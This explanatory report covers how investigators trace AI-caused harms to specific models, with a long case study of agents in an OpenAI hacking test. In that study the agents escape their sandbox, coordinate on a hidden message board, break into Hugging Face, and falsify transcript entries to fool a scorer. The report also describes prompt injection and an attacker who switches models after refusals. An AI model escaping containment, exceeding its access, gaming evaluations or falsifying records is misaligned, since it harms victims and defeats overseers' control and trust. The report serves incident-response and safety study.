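# Tracing Harms to Specific AI Models During Incidents

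## What does it mean to trace a harm to an AI model?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or nearly does. Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, which model was involved, where it was running, whose account it was using, and who was directing it. Security firms and intelligence agencies have long experience in identifying hackers. When a language model writes the deceptive email or runs the intrusion, new parties are involved, and much of the evidence is on somebody else's computers. Most of the documented cases are cyber intrusions, so the discussion focuses on them, but the same problem arises when an automated caller defrauds a pensioner of his savings.

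### What responders need to know

Someone who discovers a harm in progress needs to find out whether an AI system is involved, which model it is and who developed it, and whether the threat is still active.

Whether an AI is involved determines what evidence responders should save and whom they should call. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how fast it decays. The contents of the working memory of the chips running a model may last no longer than a single request, and the full text the model was reading usually disappears with the request too, unless logging was on. A responder who wrongly assumes the attacker is human can therefore lose this evidence permanently, whereas wrongly suspecting an AI only wastes some effort. Governments' options also depend on whether an AI is responsible, because if no human directs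 the AI agents, there is nobody to deter or indict. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Responders use the identity of the model and its developer to decide where to send a request for help. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look up the attacker's account and cut it off. But if the attacker is running a downloaded copy, no company can do that, and responders have to defend the target directly.

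The choice between containment and patient investigation depends on persistence, the continued ability of a model, an operator or some leftover access to cause harm after the first response. If the threat is still active, responders may have to isolate machines and block accounts at once, even if that destroys evidence or warns the attacker.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the response goes well. An AI provider discovers that a customer has used its model to prepare tailored phishing emails against staff of an electricity grid. It studies its records, blocks the network addresses tied to the customer and phones a government agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes the addresses to the police. Nobody had to work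 out which model was involved, because the provider discovered the misuse itself. If the grid's staff had found the emails first, they would have had only the suspicious text and would not have known which company to contact.

### How a model runs, and who keeps the records

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted so that the model produces useful text. Each saved version of those numbers is a checkpoint. A model family sold under one name may include many checkpoints, and anyone can create another by training a copy further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

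A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, and the provider can log the exchange and end it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. An open-weight model can also be hosted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open models to customers and can tie their requests to an account. So a responder who learns that a model is open-weight still has to find out where the copy involved was running.

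A model on its own only turns text into more text. To act in the world, it needs a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The harness combines the standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request, passes the model's output to a browser or a command line, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. A model working in such a loop is an agent. The operator often runs the harness on their own machine while the model runs on a provider's servers. The harness reaches the model through an account, usually with a secret key that works for whoever holds it.

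Each of these layers leaves records. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them for criminal investigators. The table lists the main ones by layer, along with what the victim can see.

| Layer | Typical records | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and checkpoints | Saved versions, base model, training data and settings | Developer (others may hold downloaded copies of the parameters) |
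| Hosting | Requests, responses, usage and billing logs | Company running the model |
| Harness | System prompt, tool calls, agent memory, configuration files, access keys | Operator, or the firm that deployed the agent |
| Account | Account details, sessions, payments | Company running the model |
| Affected system | Network traffic, source accounts, commands and files left behind | Victim |

The evidence needed to trace a harm can be split between parties who each see only part of it. Chocron and colleagues describe a gap in which the victim sees what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the provider sees the account and its requests but not their outside effects. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the most durable evidence, such as checkpoints and training data, often explains the most and is held by the party furthest from the harm. Even that party may have updated or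 retired the model before anyone examines it. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a firm that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and logging more of it raises privacy problems.

Staeves and colleagues note that billing logs may be the only evidence available when investigators can't access the model itself. Configuration files can also link a harness to the outside services it depends on, so an access key left on a seized laptop may lead investigators to an account.

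### Levels of attribution

"Which AI did it?" can have at least six different answers:

1. **Model family**: the line of models, and usually with it the developer.
2. **Exact checkpoint**: the particular saved version that produced the output.
3. **Deployment**: the installation in which it ran, with its harness, instructions and settings, such as one bank's customer-service assistant.
4. **Account**: the customer record under which the requests reached the model.
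5. **Human operator**: the person who set the agent going.
6. **Responsible organisation**: the company, criminal group or state on whose behalf that person acted.

The scale in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) has two steps between family and checkpoint: the version line and the variant (such as a fast or large edition). The paper describes the exact checkpoint as "rarely attainable" for an outside examiner. A product's own label is weak evidence of which model it runs. The paper mentions coding products that run another company's open model under their own brand, and free tools that advertise a premium model but switch to a cheaper one when demand is high.

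An invented example shows how little an answer at one level reveals about the next. A museum finds that an intruder has copied its donor database, and a script left on the server points to a model family called Heron. Heron's developer hosts four checkpoints and has published a fifth for download, so the family name alone does not establish that logs exist. The developer finds matching requests to a hosted checkpoint. They came from a travel-booking app built on Heron, and the app's records lead to the account of a dentist whose password the intruder had stolen. The intruder is a freelancer, and no logs show who paid him.

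Responders do not always need to trace a harm that far. Suspending the dentist's account would stop the copying that night, although the dentist has done nothing wrong. A prosecutor needs to identify the freelancer, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify his client with much more certainty. Tracing also does not have to start at the first step. A provider that notices abuse on its own service starts with the account and works outwards.

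### Cause and liability

Even if investigators prove that Heron wrote the script, the theft might have happened without the model's help. The freelancer had a list of targets and perhaps a ready-made tool that would have done the job by the weekend. Attributing the script to Heron shows that the model took part in the theft, but not what difference it made, which is a question of causation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts an event as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. That rule excludes cases where an AI was merely present, but it can still include harms that would have happened without one.

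A further causal question is why the system behaved as it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an imaginary case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Everybody knows which assistant did it. The model's provider, who can inspect the training data, traces the behaviour with high confidence to tampered fine-tuning examples. The firm, which has only its own logs and documents, can show that the suspect document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. This supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs, from a model that the provider has since changed, and cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what it read. Because Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the case and set the confidence levels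 themselves, it illustrates their reasoning but does not test it. Still, the reasoning seems right, and their list of possible causes sensibly includes the case where a properly working model produces a harmful result without any attack.

Even complete records may not link an AI's action to the human input that prompted it. Staeves and colleagues judge that established methods can recover the actions an AI took, but that making this link needs new techniques. Without the link, it is hard to attribute a malicious action to a person.

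Legal liability is a separate question, because the law can place it on someone who neither built the model nor wanted the harm. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, counts as its provider, even if another firm trained the underlying model. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

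*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two general ways to assign responsibility. One is based on intention, meaning whether the party chose freely and knew the facts. The other is based on negligence, meaning whether the party caused the damage and should have foreseen it. The dentist is not responsible under the intention test, but a lawyer might ask whether the dentist was negligent about the password.

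Laypeople's intuitions don't closely match either scheme. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which participants gave the AI the greater causal role when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, and gave it to the human when the human had set both. Participants also judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the harm. Such findings help predict how a jury or the public will react, but they are not evidence of what happened in a given incident.

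### Misuse, malfunction and unintended action

In *AI Incident Management*, a briefing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguish attacks on AI systems from harms that AI systems cause. They divide these harms into misuse, such as a state running hacking operations through several accounts with one provider, and malfunction, such as a model inventing facts or reinforcing a user's delusions.

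With agents, it helps to distinguish a third kind, in which the system competently pursues its task by means nobody asked for. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-inducing messages work, and escalates to harassment. Their extreme example is a real incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models.

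Responders need to know whether an operator is malicious or has lost control of an agent, because the two will behave differently. A malicious operator will hide, switch accounts and disguise the traffic, while one who has lost control may welcome a call and be able to shut the agent down. The victim's logs can look much the same in both cases. Prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in an email hijacks an agent that reads it, complicates this further because the account belongs to an honest operator and the culprit is whoever planted the text. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which model is inside a harmful system, so it often stays unclear whether someone misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm.

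### What carries over from cyberattacks

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the classic account of naming an attacker online, describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The tactical level covers how the intrusion worked, the operational level covers the attack's architecture and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because investigators can learn an attacker's method from code but seldom the motive. The quality of the answer depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have and the adversary's skill.

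Investigators normally want to identify an organisation, but they often do it by first identifying a person. In one example, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started with the online handle "cpyy", linked it to a named man through registration data, and then used the man's own photographs to place him at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. An account with an AI provider can serve as the same kind of starting point.

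The older methods of attributing cyberattacks still apply, especially the practice of stating degrees of confidence, but some familiar clues are now less useful. Rid and Buchanan explain that rare code can help identify an attacker, while commonly used code hardly helps. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared such unusual components with Duqu, a later spying program, that researchers were reasonably certain the same people had written both. A popular AI model is more like commonly used code, since many people have access to it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of simulated attacks by AI agents, warns that agents with the same model and tools produce the same network scans, login attempts and command sequences, so real attackers who adopted them would become harder to tell apart. An attacker's apparent skill is also a weaker clue. Stuxnet was so difficult to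 build and test that few suspects could have made it, but an attacker who rents a capable model no longer needs all the skill that the attack displays.

One operator can also use several models. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Neither company's logs would contain the whole campaign, and if one company had suspended him, he would still have had the other's model.

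## How was the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion identified?

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. For about a week the company knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability and did not know that they had reached another company's systems. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's test on 20 July, when they compared records and found the same stolen credentials, server name and outside account in both. The companies and a team of outside reviewers have since published long accounts, which make it possible to reconstruct who knew what on each day.

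| Date (2026) | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning its research network; staff let the test continue | – |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server | – |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the break-in | An intruder was in its systems; it cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | What Hugging Face had published | An autonomous agent was responsible, model unknown |
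| 17 July | As a customer, it might have lost data | No change |
| 19 July | Agents were attacking its own research systems | No change |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The intruder probably came from OpenAI |
| 21 July | Told the public | – |

### The signals OpenAI missed

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives flawed software and must build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the agents' full ability, it left off some of the safeguards that its commercial models carry. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, an internal server that fetches packages from outside. They were supposed to work alone, but they discovered that they could leave notes for each other on this server. Later, they discovered that they could also reach the internet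 through it.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first such note to 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

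The agents' activity then grew so heavy that Artifactory crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

By 5 July, OpenAI had most of the relevant information, but it was spread among different people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were unaware of the message board and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. This is hard to excuse, since responders had described the board eight days earlier. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

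None of the signals pointed to Hugging Face, because the break-in had not happened yet. But if OpenAI had understood in early July that agents in this test could get online, it would have had good reason to check its own runs as soon as Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown agent. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were frank in their reasoning, but OpenAI was judging its own monitor after studying the incident.

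### What Hugging Face could work out alone

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July agents tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing secrets, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on it. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By the time the intrusion ended on 13 July, they had copied private source code.

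Some accounts date the attack from 9 July instead, because they include the agents' takeover of a machine outside Hugging Face, which they then used as their base. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its own systems for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face must have detected the intrusion by Monday 13 July, when it cut the agents off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". *The five-day gap*, Cameron's analysis for law firms, gives the publication date as the date of detection and says Hugging Face learned the culprit five days later. The public therefore learned the answer at least eight days after the detection.

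Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. It then ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours where the company would have expected days. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack from end to end, and it gave several grounds:

- The attacker had carried out many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.
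- The channel that carried its orders kept moving between public web services.
- The software behind it looked like a harness made for security research.

This inference turned out to be right. The harness clue was a particularly good one, given that the agents were taking a hacking test.

Hugging Face reported that it did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Neither was the case. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems with safeguards deliberately reduced, so OpenAI had no rogue customer to suspend. Most of them used a model that OpenAI had never released.

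Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said the attack's sophistication made the company suspect a leading AI lab. Cameron replies that suspicion is not attribution and concludes that attribution failed. That conclusion seems fair as far as identifying the model goes, but too harsh on the investigation as a whole. Within days, Hugging Face had established that it was dealing with an autonomous agent and had saved the records that would settle the remaining questions.

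### How the two sets of records matched

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had reached its data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

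The trail that led to the answer started inside OpenAI:

1. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. Responders linked it to ExploitGym runs and began stopping them that afternoon. They saw no connection to Hugging Face.
2. They discovered that an earlier run had used a file stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. By analysing the file they identified a single customer account there that the agents had been using to store stolen data and attack tools.
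3. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
4. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to its own intrusion.
5. Hugging Face added that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same Organization 1 account, had turned up in its investigation.

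OpenAI concluded the same day that its agents had probably been the intruder, and it announced this on 21 July.

The three matches differ in strength. The agents had collected some of their credentials from public leaks, so a shared credential might only mean that two attackers had read the same leak. OpenAI is suitably cautious and writes that this match made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It does not specify whether the two credentials were leaked user tokens or secrets taken from inside Hugging Face. Internal secrets would be much better evidence. The Organization 1 account has a similar weakness because its password had also leaked.

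The server name is stronger evidence because it belonged to a particular company, but an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it. OpenAI also started from its own test runs and found an account full of Hugging Face's credentials, which such an attacker could not easily have arranged. The three matches together make coincidence unlikely, and the agents' records later confirmed the connection in detail.

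Misidentifying the model could have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks an international crisis would have followed if the model had come from a Chinese company.

Infrastructure records led to the developer, OpenAI, which then looked up which models it had been running. This order was unusual, as one might expect investigators to recognise the model from its behaviour, infer the developer and then ask it for logs. Hugging Face could see a server name but not what was running behind it, while OpenAI had a view of its own test runs without being able to see that one of them had ended in another company's network.

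Neither company credits fingerprinting of the model's outputs with any part of the identification. Fingerprinting would have been difficult here anyway, because it relies on comparison with known models, and only a small number of OpenAI staff had ever used the model that did most of the damage. At best, an outside examiner might have noticed a resemblance to OpenAI's released models.

The identification also depended a good deal on luck. OpenAI says the alert on 19 July was set off by agents that had gone on to attack its research systems, and that this activity played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. Some of the agents active there that day ran on another unreleased model, which had picked up material left behind by the earlier agents. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that this last attack was broad enough to be noticed and so exposed everything.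 If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might not have looked for a connection for some time. Hugging Face might have found the connection itself, since it had the server name, but OpenAI does not explain when Hugging Face first noticed the name or whether it revealed the server's owner.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, seems to give its security team too much credit. It said the team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The team did discover the activity of 19 July internally, but Hugging Face had removed the agents six days before that and had already disclosed the intrusion publicly. OpenAI learned that the activity was connected to the intrusion from Hugging Face's reply about the credentials.

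### What Hugging Face's later timeline added

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline. Its summary, which Schneier quotes, describes about 17,600 attacker actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

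Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had directed their campaign from a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. While Hugging Face was removing the agents from its systems, it retrieved some of their logs from the machine running this application. It then matched the logs with records from its own platform to connect the agents' commands to their effects on its servers. Many of the agents' files were encrypted, and Hugging Face decoded most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself after commercial models had refused the work.

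According to the summary, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. A thief looking for things to sell would probably have taken more, so the choice of target supports the view that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

The total had barely changed since 16 July, when Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 events. The company therefore seems to have had most of the attacker's action log when it wrote that it could not name the model. The log recorded the agents' actions in detail, but it was not enough to identify the model that had issued the commands.

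By 27 July, OpenAI had come forward. It contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, which cites OpenAI for the first part of the incident, the escape from the sandbox. The timeline is strong evidence of what happened on the base machine and inside Hugging Face, but it does not independently confirm what happened inside OpenAI.

### Telling the two models apart

OpenAI's description of the models became more precise over five weeks. On 21 July it attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed out that the company had mentioned two models without saying there were only two. On 28 July OpenAI corrected the impression that the second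 model would soon go on sale, describing it as an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. The August report names two models in the intrusion and gives the prototype the main role.

OpenAI could tell the models apart because every agent run leaves a transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions. It was difficult to find the runs involved in the intrusion among tens of thousands, but once investigators had found them, they could see which model each had used.

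The best description of that search comes from the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This selection risked missing agents that had helped in less obvious ways. OpenAI later supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the main message board's address followed by the letters agents used to begin their messages. There were 1,074 such transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol.

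The reviewers tested how complete this collection was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol, but they cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

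The two models also did different things. Agents running on the research model carried out the main chain of the break-in, from the first stolen secrets to the private source code. Sol's agents mostly followed. One repeated a technique that another agent had already used and gained control of a different server, but failed to go further. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

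Even so, the harm is hard to divide between the two models. One of Sol's agents read ten protected rows of data with a credential it had found on the message board. If an agent on the research model had stolen that credential, both models contributed to the loss, and saying that Sol took the data would be accurate but incomplete. A responder who shut down only the model that appeared in the victim's logs at that moment would have left the other one running, with access to the same shared notes.

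The transcripts are not fully reliable. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read them, and they developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The reviewers found such falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, often because the agent's virtual computer had been reset. These problems cast little doubt on which model did most of the work, but they make an agent's log weaker evidence than records the agent cannot alter, such as the victim's own.

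### Where the outside review agrees and disagrees

Wijk and colleagues support OpenAI's account of which two models were involved and its claim that the research model was dominant. Their transcripts also fit Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

The accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. The reviewers found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents wrongly thought that the scorer would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, and many were confident that they had been given impossible tasks. So they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. OpenAI's August summary includes this point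 about the scorer but still describes the search for solutions as a main reason for the intrusion.

The reviewers' explanation is more convincing because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the agents' actions. According to both explanations, no human had ordered the attack, which is what a responder would most need to know.

OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation from it. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of how OpenAI discovered its role between 17 and 20 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is believable, partly because it embarrasses OpenAI and partly because Hugging Face took part in the crucial exchange and could contradict it.

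The reviewers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at around $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They relied on OpenAI for the transcripts and could not run the research model themselves. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The reviewers noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

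## What do the traces of an incident show about AI involvement?

Hugging Face could tell from its log that an AI agent had broken in, but not which model the agent ran on. Investigators of other attacks have had the same problem. An intruder's behaviour, such as its speed or the way it handles errors, can suggest that an AI was involved. To identify the model, investigators usually need a direct trace, meaning something the AI system or its harness used or produced, such as a saved prompt, an instruction file or an access key. Victims can see the intruder's behaviour in their own logs, but most direct traces are on the attacker's machines.

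### What speed proves

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service by an attacker using CyberStrikeAI, a harness built for hacking. The attack involved eight user identities in four customer accounts over 16 days. Amazon's request log recorded one burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds.

The 141-millisecond burst proves that the requests were automated. No human could type requests 2.5 milliseconds apart, and a large language model could hardly read one answer and compose the next request in that time. The requests must have gone out in parallel, or from a loop that a person or a model had prepared beforehand. A loop that a human programmer wrote without AI would have left the same log. Elastic calls the intrusion AI-run, and its identification of the harness is much stronger evidence for that claim than the speed of the burst.

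Ordinary software routinely produces such bursts. Elastic publishes an alert, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, for rapid requests that list what a cloud account contains. It lists inventory scripts, monitoring systems, deployment tools and security scanners as innocent causes, and advises analysts to check whether the identity making the requests belongs to a known automated process. Elastic rates the alert as low severity.

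Speed is better evidence of AI involvement when the fast step requires some understanding. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes activity on one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers. The server posed as a connector between AI models and outside tools. A visitor asked which tools were available and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that returned cloud credentials. The visitor then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

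Amazon had invented the tools, so no one could have written their names into a script in advance, although a script that searched the descriptions for the word "credentials" might have made the same choice. The later actions averaged about eight seconds each, which is quick for a person but very slow for a script. A model that reads each result before writing the next command might well work at about that pace.

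### Parallel work, error recovery and style

Agents can try many ways into a system at once. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the cloud-security company Wiz linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator tried stolen credentials, public sign-up pages, password resets and open storage in parallel. At one target, the requests came from more than 220 network addresses because almost every request went through a different household or internet-provider connection.

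Criminals have long run large networks of hijacked computers, so parallel activity alone is weak evidence of AI. How each thread of the attack responds to failure is stronger evidence. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain that conventional automated attacks follow the same steps on every machine, whereas agents can adapt at each step. If a command fails and the next one fixes the problem named in the error message, something has probably read that message. In a campaign that Google's investigators studied, the attacker stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, and the troubleshooting ran without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

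Recovery from errors points to AI mainly when it is fast and specific and covers problems that a programmer would not have foreseen. A skilled human also reads error messages, and a good script can include fallbacks for common failures.

Naming style is another clue. The agents in Wiz's cases put words like "pentest", "probe" and "recon" into usernames and the names of resources they create, along with task numbers that go up by one each time. An intruder trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to do this, but human security testers use the same words. The harness may also add the labels whichever model it is running. The numbers were more useful for tracing the operator. Wiz grouped the attacks into one campaign using the rising count across different victims, an unusual build of a common software library, and overlapping network addresses.

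Code and comments can also look machine-written, for example when a short script comes with an explanation of every step. This suggests that a model wrote the script, but a person may have run it, since many programmers now have models write their code. Whether a model wrote a file is also hard to judge. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reports on 6,360 files that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from a hacking group's exposed server. Talos found strong signs of AI-assisted creation in 209 of them, about 3%. The rest were mixed, inconclusive or only potentially AI-assisted.

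The Talos researchers used language models to help analyse the files. The models did well at summarising scripts and matching them to their output logs, but deciding whether AI had written a file needed much more human review because the risk of unsupported conclusions was higher. The figure of 209 is therefore best read as a count of the clear cases, since the group may have used AI for many of the other files.

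An investigator can't tell how strongly any of these clues points to AI without knowing how often human attackers and ordinary scripts leave the same clue. Mittelsteadt and colleagues judged in May 2026 that knowledge of agents' signatures and behaviour was "almost entirely lacking". Case reports published since then have added many examples, but only of attacks that somebody already believed to involve AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect agents to vary their behaviour enough that any signature will stop working sooner than it would for a conventional attack.

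### Human and automated steps in the 3AM attack

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026), the security firm Bitdefender's analysis of an attack on British schools, makes the most careful use of behavioural evidence. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into one school's network and then connected it to others, using mostly tools that come with Windows. Baciu concludes that a human and a model probably shared the work.

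The argument rests on the gaps between commands. On 13 September the attacker made four attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Time since the previous attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 41 seconds | None |
| 3 | 49 seconds | One call within the command |
| 4 | 47 seconds | Complete rewrite for a different Windows tool |

Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, regardless of how much of the command had changed. A person would probably take longer to rewrite a command than to make a small change to it. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Earlier that day, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, which looks like somebody reading the output and deciding what to do. Baciu infers that a person chose the steps and a model handled the retries.

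The content of the commands supports this. One call to the schools' backup software used a port and a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script, output with its own labels, and files recording which steps had finished.

This is much better evidence than Elastic's burst of requests, because Baciu compares the attacker's retries with each other. A slow connection might explain a 47-second delay, but not why a rewrite took no longer than a repeat. Still, nine retries are not many, and a person with a list of prepared alternatives could paste in a whole new command as quickly as an edited one. The mistakes and the timing together make a model's involvement likely, though neither would be convincing alone.

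Bitdefender could not examine the machine the attacker worked from. Baciu therefore cannot say which model was involved, whether it ran locally or on a provider's servers, or even whether a person was copying text back and forth between a chatbot and the schools' network. In that last case, a model would have written the commands, but no agent would have been running the attack. The responders' immediate work would have been much the same in each case, because they had to close the connections between the schools' networks. Baciu notes that such connections are rare enough that an alarm triggered by them would be simple and useful.

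### What counts as a direct trace

A prompt is the clearest trace an operator can leave, because it records what they asked for in their own words. Talos has collected many logs of prompts from attackers' machines. Biasini (2026) explains in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the computer where they run. The logs can reveal the operator's language, skill and aims, which a victim's records rarely contain.

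A log may identify the program more reliably than the model. Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several companies, so a log showing that it was used may not show which model was running. An operator may also change models partway through a task. Talos watched one attacker abandon a model that was refusing requests and switch to an uncensored version, which finished the task. If investigators had recovered only the log of the refusals, they would have known only about the model that refused.

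Instruction files tell an agent what its job is and how to do it. In the credential thefts that Google investigated, the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prewritten playbooks. The attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud systems, and the attack traffic then came from that organisation's own addresses. An attacker who works from a victim's systems may leave instruction files where the victim's investigators can find them.

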